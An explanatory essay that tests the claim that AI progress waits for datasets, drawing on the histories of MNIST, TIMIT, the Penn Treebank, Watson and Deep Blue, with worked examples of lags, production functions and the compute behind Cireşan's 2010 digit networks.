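# Datasets that existed long before the methods that exploited them

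## The claim that AI progress waits for data

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a computer program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Progress in machine learning draws on data (the examples), ideas (the methods for learning from them) and compute (the arithmetic available for training and experiments). Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

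Data gating is the popular claim that advances in AI wait for a suitable dataset more than for ideas or computing power. It matters to people who fund or forecast AI research, because money has the most effect when spent on whichever of the three is scarcest. The history of some of the field's best-known datasets fits the claim poorly. Collections of handwritten digits, recorded sentences, annotated English text, encyclopedia articles and digitised books were all available for years, in some cases decades, before neural networks made good use of them.

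### A digit classifier, step by step

The handwritten digits are the easiest example of how this kind of learning works. Michael Nielsen builds a small classifier for them in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. The program takes a scan of one digit and outputs which digit it is.

Nielsen's examples come from MNIST, a dataset that Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges made in the 1990s from scans belonging to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, which the program receives as a list of 784 numbers between 0 (white) and 1 (black). Each image also has a label, which gives the correct digit from 0 to 9. The program learns from a training set of 60,000 labelled images.

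A neural network is a set of simple formulas arranged in layers. Nielsen's has 784 inputs, a middle ("hidden") layer of 15 neurons and an output layer of 10 neurons, one for each digit. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products plus a constant, and passes the sum *z* through a squashing function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), whose output lies between 0 and 1. The network's answer is the digit whose output neuron has the highest value. The network has 11,935 adjustable weights and constants, which start out random, so its first answers are useless.

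Training adjusts the network's weights. For an image *x*, the desired output *y* is a row of ten numbers with a 1 in the place of the right digit and 0 everywhere else, and the network's actual output is *a*. Nielsen measures the error over *n* images with a cost, *C* = (1/2*n*) Σ‖*y*(*x*) − *a*‖². The cost is more useful for training than a count of right answers because it changes smoothly, while a tiny change to one weight usually leaves the count the same and so gives no clue about which way to move the weight. Training then moves each weight *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, *w* → *w* − η ∂*C*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step. In practice the program estimates the slopes from a few randomly chosen images. Using ten images instead of 60,000 takes 6,000 times less computation per estimate, and many rough steps lower the cost faster than a few exact ones.

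Finding the slopes takes the most computation. A crude method is to change one weight slightly, run the network again, see how much the error changes, and repeat this 11,935 times for a single step. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward sweep. It starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule from calculus layer by layer, reusing the results from each layer to compute the slopes in the layer before. Several people discovered the method independently. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular.

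Running one image through Nielsen's network takes about 24,000 floating-point operations, or about 70,000 with the backward sweep, so one pass through all 60,000 images takes about 4 billion. A computer that does a million operations a second needs more than an hour for each pass, and training takes many passes. Larger networks need far more computation. Understanding AI compares a document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998, which had 60,000 adjustable numbers, with the 2012 image recogniser AlexNet, which had 60 million.

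MNIST also has a test set of 10,000 images, from different writers, that the program never trains on. The test error rate is the share of these that the network gets wrong. Nielsen's 74-line program classifies over 96 per cent correctly, so it makes fewer than 400 mistakes. The separate test matters because a network can overfit, which means it memorises the training examples and does worse on new ones. A network that had stored all 60,000 training images would score perfectly on them but might still be useless on new ones.

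*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, traces what may be the first train-test split to the computer scientist Woody Bledsoe. Around 1960, he had a set of characters from 50 writers and used 40 writers' characters for training and the other 10 writers' for testing.

Another worry about old datasets is that the whole field has been tuning its methods against the same test images for decades. This can be checked directly for MNIST, because its makers prepared 60,000 test images but published only 10,000. In *Cold Case* (2019), Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou reconstructed the missing 50,000 and tried well-known methods on them. A network of a 1990s design misclassified 0.82 per cent of the familiar images and 1.08 per cent of the reconstructed ones. The published error rates are therefore a little too low, but the ranking of methods broadly held up, and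 a history of progress mostly needs the ranking. Yadav and Bottou also note that an error rate of 1 per cent on 10,000 images has a margin of about 0.2 points either way.

### Two versions of the claim

In 2016 Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* that many major AI breakthroughs may have had to wait for high-quality training datasets rather than new algorithms. By his count, six famous results came on average about eighteen years after the key algorithm but less than three years after the key dataset. He thought that building datasets deliberately might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

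The idea was not new, and it looks right in at least one case. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 letters and digits from 50 writers. Bledsoe split these characters into training and test sets and got about 60 per cent of the test characters wrong. He said that there were too few data and that 1,000 alphabets might be necessary. According to Hardt and Recht, a later team at the Stanford Research Institute reduced the error to 31.7 per cent (12 per cent on digits alone) and still asked for larger and better datasets, with hundreds or thousands of samples of each character. MNIST's training set, which arrived decades later, has about 6,000 of each digit. Researchers in the 1960s thought they were short of data, though they could hardly have found out what they would run short of next.

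Jack Morris put the claim more strongly in *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025), an essay that the magazine Freethink reprinted from his newsletter. He boils recent progress down to four breakthroughs and ties each to a source of data:

- Deep neural networks took off in 2012, when AlexNet won an image recognition competition. The source was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.
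- Transformers, a network design that Google proposed in 2017, led to the language models BERT and GPT in 2018. The source was the text of the internet.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, he dates to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of 2022. The source was those judgements.
- Reasoning models began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The source was "verifiers", tools such as calculators and compilers that can check a model's output.

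Morris argues that the underlying methods were old. He traces the main way of training language models on text to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the reinforcement learning behind the last two breakthroughs to methods from 1992. He suggests that without AlexNet, some other design would perhaps have coped with ImageNet, and that without transformers, researchers might have trained an older kind of network on the web. As evidence he cites a team that spent about a year adjusting a rival to the transformer until it did roughly as well on the same data. He infers that a dataset limits what any method can learn from it, and concludes that people who want progress should look for new data.

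Whether the claim holds depends on what "unlocked" means. ImageNet fits the ordinary sense, because somebody built the dataset and the results followed. Morris writes that transformers unlocked training on the internet, but web text doesn't fit that sense, because it had been accumulating for more than two decades before transformers appeared in 2017. Compilers and calculators are older still, and what was new in 2024 was a way of learning from them at scale. Somebody did have to collect the human judgements for RLHF, but they did so because a method that could use them already existed.

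Morris describes each milestone as the first time that its data source "was used at scale". That description fits whether the dataset or the method came last, so it can't show that data was the constraint. His own forecast undermines the claim. He thinks the next source might be YouTube, which receives some 500 hours of new video a minute, and that Google will train on it as soon as models are efficient enough or computers are big enough. In that forecast, the data already exists, and ideas and compute are the constraint.

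Perhaps he means only that a model's training data matters more than its design. That may well be true, and the tie between the transformer and its rival gives it some support, although both were modern designs and neither had to run on a computer from 1995. But data can be important without being scarce, and data gating requires that data was the binding constraint, the input whose increase alone would have improved results most at the time.

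### Hinton's four reasons

Hinton, one of the three authors of the 1986 paper, has given his own account of what was scarce. Backpropagation had looked very promising, and yet by the 1990s most machine learning researchers had given up on it. Outside a few special designs, it did not seem able to make good use of more than one hidden layer. In lecture slides from January 2015, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton writes that everyone had drawn the wrong conclusions about the failure, and lists what he regards as the real reasons:

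1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers set the initial weights "in a stupid way".
4. They used the wrong type of non-linearity, meaning the squashing function inside each neuron.

The last two need some explaining. Backpropagation sends an error signal backwards through the layers, and at each layer it multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the squashing function. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4. With weights of about 1, a signal that passes back along a path through five layers therefore shrinks to a thousandth of its size or less, and the early layers barely learn. Smaller starting weights make this worse. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton said that the initial weights had typically been too small and that the gradients, the slopes that training relies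 on, "tended to die". In the 2015 slides, he recommends replacing σ with max(0, *z*), which has a slope of exactly 1 for any positive input.

One of the four items is data, one is compute, and two are ideas. The two ideas, changing the starting weights and changing the activation function, each take a few lines of code. Nobody needed a new dataset or a faster machine to write that code, though they might have needed both to notice how much difference it made.

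Hinton's multipliers are loose. In 2012 he said that computers had been *thousands* of times too slow and labelled datasets *hundreds* of times too small, and he did not mention the non-linearity. A little over two years later, his estimate of the shortfall in computing speed had grown a thousandfold, so it was an impression rather than a measurement. Hinton also has an interest in saying that the method was sound and lacked only data and computing power, because he argued for neural networks through the decades when few others would. However, half of his list consists of mistakes by researchers like himself.

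Researchers can find it hard to tell which input their own field is short of. The same 2012 lecture ends with a 1995 bet between Larry Jackel, who ran a research group at Bell Labs, and Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of a rival method, the support vector machine. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big networks worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Hinton concludes that both were wrong, because the limits had been practical, namely the size of the computers and datasets.

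If his list is right, fixing any single item in 1986 would have achieved little. Even with a labelled dataset thousands of times larger, computers would have been too slow to train on it. The 2015 slides also point out that almost all data has no labels, and they describe pretraining, which means training a network on a general task, often without labels, before the task of interest. A few labels can then be enough to train it for that task. Where that works, a new idea makes up for a shortage of labelled data, so the three inputs can't be neatly separated.

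### Five datasets that came early

Lag here means the time between a dataset becoming available and a method using it well. Measuring it requires a date for each event, and even the first is sometimes hard to establish.

TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, is a good example. Hardt and Recht date a CD-ROM prototype to December 1988 and an improved release to October 1990. The Linguistic Data Consortium's catalogue entry for the version it distributes, by Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, is from 1993. The US defence research agency DARPA paid for TIMIT. According to NIST's documentation, *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus*, its purpose was to help researchers study speech sounds and develop and evaluate speech recognisers. Each of 630 speakers read ten sentences, and the transcriptions mark where every word and sound begins and ends.

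MNIST also has more than one possible date. Hardt and Recht say it first appeared in a 1998 paper, but Bottou, who joined the project in the summer of 1994, recalls that the dataset was ready by then. NIST's training digits came from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high school students, whose writing was much harder to read. One aim of MNIST was to mix the two groups so that the training and test sets would resemble each other.

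The Penn Treebank is a body of American English with grammatical annotation. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes the project's first phase, from 1989 to 1992, and a letter from Marcus shows that a CD-ROM existed by September 1993. The builders partly shared the belief that AI progress waits for data. They opened the paper by describing a growing consensus that automatically extracting information from very large bodies of text would bring rapid progress. The project continued until 1996. According to Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, it had by then tagged about 7 million words, from sources as varied as nursing notes and *Wall Street Journal* articles.

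People wrote Wikipedia and digitised the books for other people to read, not for machine learning. Project Gutenberg, the oldest of the book collections, dates from 1971.

| Dataset | First release | Size | Content | Original purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIMIT | 1988 (prototype), 1990 (improved) | 6,300 recordings, about 5 hours | Read American English with time-aligned transcriptions | Studying speech sounds; building and testing speech recognisers |
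| Penn Treebank | By September 1993 | Over 4.5 million words in the first phase | English text with parts of speech marked, over half of it also with sentence structure | Research on language processing, speech recognition and linguistics |
| MNIST | 1994 | 60,000 training and 10,000 test images | Handwritten digits with labels | Comparing recognition methods on a fair test |
| Wikipedia | 2001 | Millions of articles in English, still growing | Encyclopedia text without labels | A free encyclopedia that anyone can edit |
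| Digitised books | 1971 (Project Gutenberg) | Tens of thousands of books in Project Gutenberg alone | Full text of books, without labels | Free reading |

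## What a lag can and cannot prove

The long waits for these five datasets and Wissner-Gross's average of less than three years can both be correct, because a lag depends on which breakthroughs someone counts and which date they give each dataset.

### The six cases

In Edge, Wissner-Gross took six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years. For each one, he named a key algorithm and a key dataset, and counted the years from the algorithm to the advance and from the dataset to the advance. The dates in the table follow from his intervals.

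| Advance | Key algorithm | Algorithm lag (years) | Key dataset | Dataset lag (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, 1984 | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, 1991 | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats the chess champion Garry Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout, a way of searching through possible moves, 1983 | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games ("The Extended Book"), 1991 | 6 |
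| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation, 1988 | 17 | 1.8 trillion words and word pieces from web and news pages, 2005 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, which weighs the outputs of several models, 1991 | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and similar sources, 2010 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet nears human performance at classifying objects in images, 2014 | Convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small filters, 1989 | 25 | ImageNet, 2010 | 4 |
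| DeepMind's program matches humans at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, which learns the value of actions by trial and error, 1992 | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, 2013 | 2 |
| Mean | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

To explain the difference, he suggested that the algorithms had often been "latent" in the literature until a large dataset made them useful.

At least one of the milestones looks doubtful. The speech dataset consisted largely of people reading newspaper articles aloud, which machines recognize much more easily than spontaneous conversation, so 1994 seems early for human-level recognition of spontaneous speech. A later date would lengthen both lags by the same amount.

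A bigger problem is that the table has no column for compute. Research teams usually run their most ambitious experiments on the fastest machines they can get, which are rarely more than a year or two old, so compute would have a shorter lag than data in most of these cases. If the input with the shortest lag were the scarce one, the scarce input would usually be compute, but few people would accept that as proof that only compute was holding AI back.

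### Watson's text and Watson's software

Watson was a question-answering system that IBM built to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz, against human champions. Wissner-Gross dates its text to 2010 because IBM updated it that year. But Wikipedia, the largest single source, and Project Gutenberg are both much older. Using an earlier date for Watson, one of his six cases, would change his average a good deal.

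| Date given to Watson's text | Watson's dataset lag (years) | Mean of the six lags | Median of the six lags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010, last update | 1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2001, start of Wikipedia | 10 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 1971, start of Project Gutenberg | 40 | 9.2 | 3.5 |

None of the three dates is plainly right. Project Gutenberg held a single short text in 1971, and Wikipedia in 2001 had far fewer than the 3.5 million articles that IBM copied in August 2010. But by early 2008 Watson's developers were already sorting its mistakes by whether the text or the search had failed, so they had a usable body of text well before 2010. The choice of date changes the median much less than the mean, which suggests that most of Wissner-Gross's dataset lags are short by his way of counting.

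IBM's own experiments are better evidence about what Watson lacked. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes a test from the start of the project. IBM already had a question-answering program that four people had developed over six years, and it ranked among the best three to five in a government-run evaluation. The team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and tried it on 500 old clues. Its source text contained the answers to more than 90 per cent of the clues, though not always next to the facts in the clue. The program got 13 per cent right. Human winners typically answered between 40 and 50 per cent of a game's clues and got 85 to 95 per cent of those right.

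This is close to a direct test of the "latent" algorithm idea, and the result counts against it. A good existing program with suitable text failed, and about 20 researchers then spent three years on the software before Watson reached expert level. Four weeks isn't long to adapt a program to a new kind of question, so the 13 per cent probably understates what older methods could have done, but the gap to expert level was very large.

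More text did help once the software was good. Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, in *Textual resource acquisition and engineering* (2012), kept Watson's software fixed and changed only the text it searched. They tested it on 3,508 *Jeopardy!* questions it had not seen before. With Wikipedia alone, 13 gigabytes of text, Watson answered 59.0 per cent correctly. With 59 gigabytes, including dictionaries, newswire, literature and material from the web, its score rose by 11.4 percentage points. Some of Watson's answer-scoring programs drew on other resources throughout, so the first figure isn't quite a Wikipedia-only score.

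They also ran the opposite experiment, keeping the text the same and changing the search methods. They measured how often the right answer appeared anywhere in Watson's list of candidates. Ordinary passage search over Wikipedia found it for 64.7 per cent of questions. Adding two search methods that used the fact that an encyclopedia article is about the thing in its title raised the figure to 77.1 per cent. The extra text later added 10.4 points to the same measure, so better search and four and a half times as much text produced about the same improvement.

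Even the gain from adding text came partly from ideas. Chu-Carroll and colleagues chose new sources by analysing Watson's errors, reorganised Shakespeare's plays so that each character had a document containing their lines, and used a statistical model to discard about 99 per cent of the web text they retrieved. Adding text without such care can make results worse. In earlier experiments they cite, Clarke and colleagues needed more than 50 gigabytes of web pages to beat a 3-gigabyte reference collection, and results declined beyond about 500 gigabytes.

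Compute mattered too. A contestant has only a few seconds to answer, so Watson couldn't have played with the same software and text on an ordinary computer. Welty, a member of the IBM team, said in the talk *Engineering Challenges in Building Watson* that a single question could take two hours on one processor core, but about two seconds when spread over 3,000 cores.

### Dating the algorithms

Wissner-Gross used different rules for the two columns. He took the latest version of Watson's text but mostly took the earliest ancestor of each algorithm. In five of the six cases, he describes the algorithm that ran as "a variant" of the older one, and the work often went into developing that variant.

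If Watson's text should be dated by its latest version, so should its software, which IBM described in 2010. Both lags are then one year. By the same rule, GoogLeNet's algorithm lag becomes zero because its network design was new in 2014, and ImageNet is four years older than the algorithm.

Deep Blue's Extended Book is partly an algorithm. In 1991 its designers proposed deriving opening advice automatically from a database of grandmaster games. For each of several million positions from roughly the first thirty moves, a program scored every move that grandmasters had played there. The score depended on how often and how recently they had played it, how strong the players were, how the games had ended and what commentators had written. The method was new, but it summarised opening knowledge that grandmasters had been building up for decades.

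The games did matter to Deep Blue, but mainly in the opening. Before each search, the program looked up the position in its Extended Book and could add a bonus of up to half a pawn to a move that grandmasters favoured. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue took its first nine moves from a small handmade opening book and the next eight directly from the Extended Book. It then got bonuses of 0.17 and 0.09 pawns on two moves before Kasparov played something new. From there it relied on searching 200 million positions a second. A year earlier, a configuration error had left it without the handmade book for a whole game, and it had still played the opening respectably with the Extended Book alone. Deep Blue's designers considered the Extended Book a great success.

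But Deep Blue also had the Extended Book when it lost to Kasparov in 1996, so the games weren't sufficient to win. The evidence doesn't justify calling them the key dataset, and search speed explains Deep Blue's later win at least as well.

Using the later dates for the Deep Blue, Watson and GoogLeNet algorithms reduces the mean algorithm lag from 18.2 years to 9.5. Also using the earliest date for Watson's text gives a mean dataset lag of 9.2 years, so the gap nearly disappears. This is Wissner-Gross's own procedure with the bias reversed, so 9.5 and 9.2 are no more reliable than his figures. The size of the gap depends on choices of dates that nobody made in advance.

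### Starting from datasets instead

The choice of cases creates a further problem. Wissner-Gross began with famous successes and looked back for the dataset behind each one, so his table excluded datasets on which nobody ever did anything notable. Late successes on old datasets were also likely to be missing, since a better score on a familiar test makes less news than solving a new challenge.

Looking forward from datasets, however, shows that few are widely used. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and the datasets they use. In June 2021 it listed 4,384 datasets, of which 3,760 (86 per cent) were used in fewer than five papers. Only eight, including ImageNet, MNIST and the Penn Treebank, were used in more than 500.

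The 86 per cent figure overstates how many datasets failed. Koch and colleagues counted only papers on tasks for which the catalogue listed the dataset, and the catalogue misses many papers, especially older ones. Many of the datasets were also recent and had had little time to attract users. Still, a large share of datasets evidently go almost unused. For these the lag has no end date, so an average over datasets that led to a success leaves them out.

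Unused data doesn't prove that ideas or computers were missing either. A dataset may be too small, badly labelled or worse than an existing one. Researchers also benefit from using the same datasets as their colleagues, because familiar datasets make results easier to compare and papers easier to publish. Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use is with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers on a task use all its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The median across tasks had reached 0.60 by 2020, and their statistical model showed a clear rise from 2015. A new dataset can therefore go unused for lack of attention, which isn't one of the three inputs.

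Researchers also often use datasets made for other tasks. In more than half of the tasks, such datasets accounted for at least 57.8 per cent of dataset use. In image generation, only about 7.5 per cent of papers evaluated their programs on datasets made for that purpose. In such cases the data existed before anyone thought of using it for the new task, so the lag depends partly on how long it took someone to have the idea.

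More recent counts from narrower fields show how much the results depend on where the count starts. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a survey of research that uses data about students, covers 204 papers and the 172 datasets in them. Two datasets that had won a prize in the field were each used six times, while another winner was used once. But a survey that starts from papers can't find the datasets that no paper used. *LAND* (2026) covers neuromorphic engineering, which builds sensors and chips modelled on nervous systems. There, papers cite about 14 datasets for each new one released, but that average would be the same if all the citations went to a few datasets.

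The five datasets in the previous section are also a selected group. They are famous because people eventually did impressive things with them, and they appear together because those things took a long time. They can refute the claim that a lack of data is always what holds up progress, but they can't show how often it is.

A prediction made before the outcome is a fairer test. In his essay, Wissner-Gross suggested that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standardised human examinations within a few years, given the right training datasets. Language models did later pass such examinations, but they trained with far more compute than anyone had used in 2016, so the hardware part of the prediction looks wrong. They were also transformers, a design newer than his essay, though perhaps an older design could have managed with the same text, as Morris supposes.

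### When the last arrival was the scarce input

Suppose that all the dates were beyond dispute. Wissner-Gross's argument would still need a further step, from "the dataset arrived last" to "the dataset was scarce". This step is valid if the inputs are strict complements, meaning that no amount of one can make up for a lack of another. Then progress *P* is

*P* = min(data, ideas, compute)

where each input is measured by the level of results that it would allow if the other two were plentiful. Here is an invented example:

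| Year | Data | Ideas | Compute | *P* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2000 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2010 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The breakthrough came in 2010, when fast computers arrived. Data was never scarce, and compute was the binding constraint in the years just before. But even in this favourable case, the timing shows only what the last constraint was. In 1990 ideas were scarce, and a faster computer would not have helped.

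The step fails if the inputs can substitute for each other. Economists often describe this with a product of powers,

*P* = *D*^*a* · *A*^*b* · *C*^*c*

where *D* is data, *A* is ideas, *C* is compute, and each exponent sets how strongly results respond to that input. Let *a* and *b* be 1/4 and *c* be 1/2, and suppose that a breakthrough needs *P* = 16. In 1990, *D* = 1, *A* = 16 and *C* = 16, so *P* = 1 × 2 × 4 = 8. In 2010 somebody releases a dataset 16 times larger and nothing else changes. Then *P* = 2 × 2 × 4 = 16, and the breakthrough follows immediately.

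The dataset lag is zero, and data appears to have been the bottleneck. However, four times as much compute in 1990 would have given *P* = 1 × 2 × 8 = 16, which is the same breakthrough twenty years earlier on the old data. Doubling compute raises *P* by 41 per cent at any date, while doubling data raises it by only 19 per cent. Compute was therefore the binding constraint throughout, if the comparison is between equal proportional increases. (Images and FLOP have no common unit, so equal absolute increases mean nothing. A funder would also want to know what each doubling costs.)

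Real inputs seem to behave in both ways. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* explains that ideas and compute often substitute for each other, because a method that needs fewer operations improves performance just as a faster machine does. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that in six areas of computing, gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. That fits a product better than a minimum, although it concerns only two of the three inputs. Watson's search methods and extra text also did similar jobs, but no amount of text would have made up for taking two hours to answer.

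A long lag shows that the dataset was not enough on its own, given the ideas and compute of the time, but not that data was plentiful. MNIST existed in 1994, but we can't infer from that what researchers could have done that year with a hundred times as many images.

### Rules for dates, and a better test

The lags from here on follow these rules:

- A dataset's lag starts when researchers outside the team that made it could first get it. Where a prototype or a later release would change the lag noticeably, both dates appear.
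- For a collection that keeps growing, such as Wikipedia, the founding date gives the longest possible lag and the date of the copy that researchers used gives the shortest.
- A lag ends with a named result and its score, so that anyone who prefers a different result can redo the subtraction.
- An algorithm gets the same treatment as a dataset, with a date for its ancestor and another for the version that worked.

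A rerun is better evidence than any of these dates. It repeats an old result with one input modernized and the others kept old, so the change in the result measures that input's contribution. The Watson experiments with fixed software come close to this, and Andrej Karpathy's repeat of a 1989 digit-recognition experiment is a purer example.

Reruns from both ends can also distinguish complements from substitutes. In the first invented example, giving the researchers of 1990 the computers of 2010 leaves *P* at 1, because they lack the ideas. Taking those computers away from the researchers of 2010 cuts *P* from 10 to 2. In the second example, quadrupling compute doubles *P* in either year. If an input matters much more at the modern end than at the old end, its effect depends on something else that was missing at the old end.

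A rerun has weaknesses of its own. When two inputs overlap, the order in which they are changed affects how much credit each one gets. Chu-Carroll and colleagues found that Watson did about as well with Wikipedia plus added web material as it did with their hand-picked sources, but the same technique added only about 3 points once those sources were in place. The person doing the rerun also knows which old method turned out to work, while a researcher in 1989 had to pick it out from many that didn't. A rerun can therefore reproduce the data and compute of the time more faithfully than it can reproduce what researchers knew.

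## MNIST: an old algorithm and faster computers

The makers of MNIST built it because they were short of data, so its early history supports the claim that a lack of datasets holds back progress. But the best-known result on these digits in 2010 doesn't support that claim, because it came from running a 1980s method on a graphics card.

### Where the digits came from

When researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories began work on handwriting recognition, they asked twelve friends to write each digit ten times in neat boxes. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recall in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that their programs soon got more than 99 per cent of the test digits right, so they dropped the collection as too easy.

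Next they worked with about 9,300 digits from handwritten zip codes (American postal codes) on real envelopes, supplied by the US Postal Service and its consultants. A 1989 version of the set had 7,291 training digits and 2,007 test digits. A program had cut the zip codes into single digits, sometimes badly, so a vertical piece of a 7 could look like a 1 and have the wrong label. Such damaged characters made up about 2 per cent of the test set. As the programs improved, the group realised that they were "starved for training data". The test set was also too small, since an error rate of 3 per cent came to only 60 mistakes. The Postal Service did not want AT&T to pass the digits on, so other groups had to cut up the zip codes themselves, and no two groups could compare their results properly.

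NIST's handwriting collection, on two CD-ROMs, was large enough, but NIST ran a competition in which the training digits came from census workers and the test digits from high school students. Many entrants had error rates below 1 per cent on digits held back from the training data, but did much worse on the test. LeCun, Cortes and Burges therefore put digits from 250 of the 500 students into a new training set and digits from the other 250 into a new test set, and filled both up to 60,000 with digits from the census workers. The test set was later cut to 10,000 images. Yadav and Bottou traced these and found that 4,999 of them came from only 48 census workers. Those digits are so clean that they cause few of the errors, so in practice the test depends on about 5,000 student digits.

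Yadav and Bottou give 1998 as the year of MNIST's release, so the lag for outsiders starts then. Outsiders could have obtained the same handwriting from NIST in 1992, though in a rawer form.

### LeNet-5

LeNet-1, a network the group had designed for the zip codes, had about 2,600 adjustable weights and got 1.7 per cent of the MNIST test digits wrong. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, explain that it was too small to make full use of the 60,000 training images. They built LeNet-4, with 17,000 weights and an error rate of 1.1 per cent, and then LeNet-5, with 60,000 weights.

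All three are convolutional networks. In a plain network like Nielsen's, every neuron in the first hidden layer receives the whole image, while in LeNet-5 each one receives a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. These neurons form six grids. All the neurons in a grid share the same 25 weights and one constant, so each grid detects a single small feature, such as the end of a stroke, everywhere in the image. The layer has 122,304 connections but only 6 × 26 = 156 adjustable numbers. The next layer averages blocks of four neighbouring values, so the exact position of a feature matters less, and then the pattern repeats. Sharing weights makes it harder for a network to memorise its training images, but it does not reduce the arithmetic, because the computer still has to process every connection, and LeNet-5 has 345,308 of them.

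Training LeNet-5 for 20 passes through the 60,000 images took two to three days on a 200 MHz processor. The test error was 0.95 per cent. When LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 randomly distorted copies of the training images, the error fell to 0.8 per cent. They also trained the network on 15,000 and 30,000 images, and concluded that it would do still better with more than 60,000. In 1989, they write, a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training and more data than Bell Labs had, so nobody considered it.

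Plain networks did much worse in the same comparison. One with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons got 4.5 per cent wrong, and one with two hidden layers of 1,000 and 150 neurons got 2.95 per cent. These results made plain networks look like the wrong design for images. Neural networks in general were also going out of fashion. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, remarked that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

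### A plain network with twelve million weights

At IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, went back to the plain network and asked whether deep versions really didn't work or just needed more training time. Their procedure had few parts:

1. Build a plain network with between two and nine hidden layers, and set its weights to random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05. The squashing function was one that LeCun and colleagues had used in 1998.
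2. Deform all 60,000 training images slightly, by rotating, slanting, stretching and warping them at random.
3. Show the network one deformed image at a time, and use ordinary backpropagation to adjust every weight after each image.
4. After each pass, make the adjustment step a little smaller, go back to the original images and deform them afresh.
5. Keep the version of the network that does best on the undeformed training images, and score it on the test set.

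Hardly any image was repeated during training, so the whole original training set could be used for validation in the last step. Five networks were trained on one GTX 280 graphics card.

| Neurons in the hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49 |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41 |
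| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35 |
| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44 |

The largest network had 200 times as many weights as LeNet-5. It misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, and for 30 of those its second-ranked answer was correct.

Backpropagation through so many layers was supposed to fail, because the error signal shrinks on its way back. Cireşan and colleagues had neither layer-by-layer pretraining nor the non-linearity that Hinton later recommended. The sheer width of their layers probably helped. Along a single path the signal shrinks badly, since no starting weight is larger than 0.05. But a neuron adds up the signals from all the *n* neurons in the layer above, and a sum of *n* random contributions grows with √*n*. The starting weights have a typical size of 0.029, and the squashing function has a slope of about 1.14 near zero, so at each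 layer the signal changes by a factor of roughly

0.029 × √*n* × 1.14

With 100 neurons in a layer, the factor is 0.33 and the signal soon fades. With 1,000 neurons it is 1.04, and the signal passes through almost unchanged as long as the neurons stay near the middle of their range. The starting weights that Hinton listed as a mistake are therefore about right if the network is wide enough, and widening it only takes more compute.

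### The same run on a 1990s processor

Cireşan and colleagues measured the graphics card as 40 times faster than an ordinary processor of the time at running and training the network. They also estimated that processor cores had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried plain networks on MNIST. Putting these together for the largest network:

- On the graphics card, training took 114.5 hours.
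- On an ordinary processor of 2010, it would have taken 114.5 × 40 = 4,580 hours, or about 190 days.
- On a 1990s processor, it would have taken 4,580 × 20 = 91,600 hours, or about ten and a half years.

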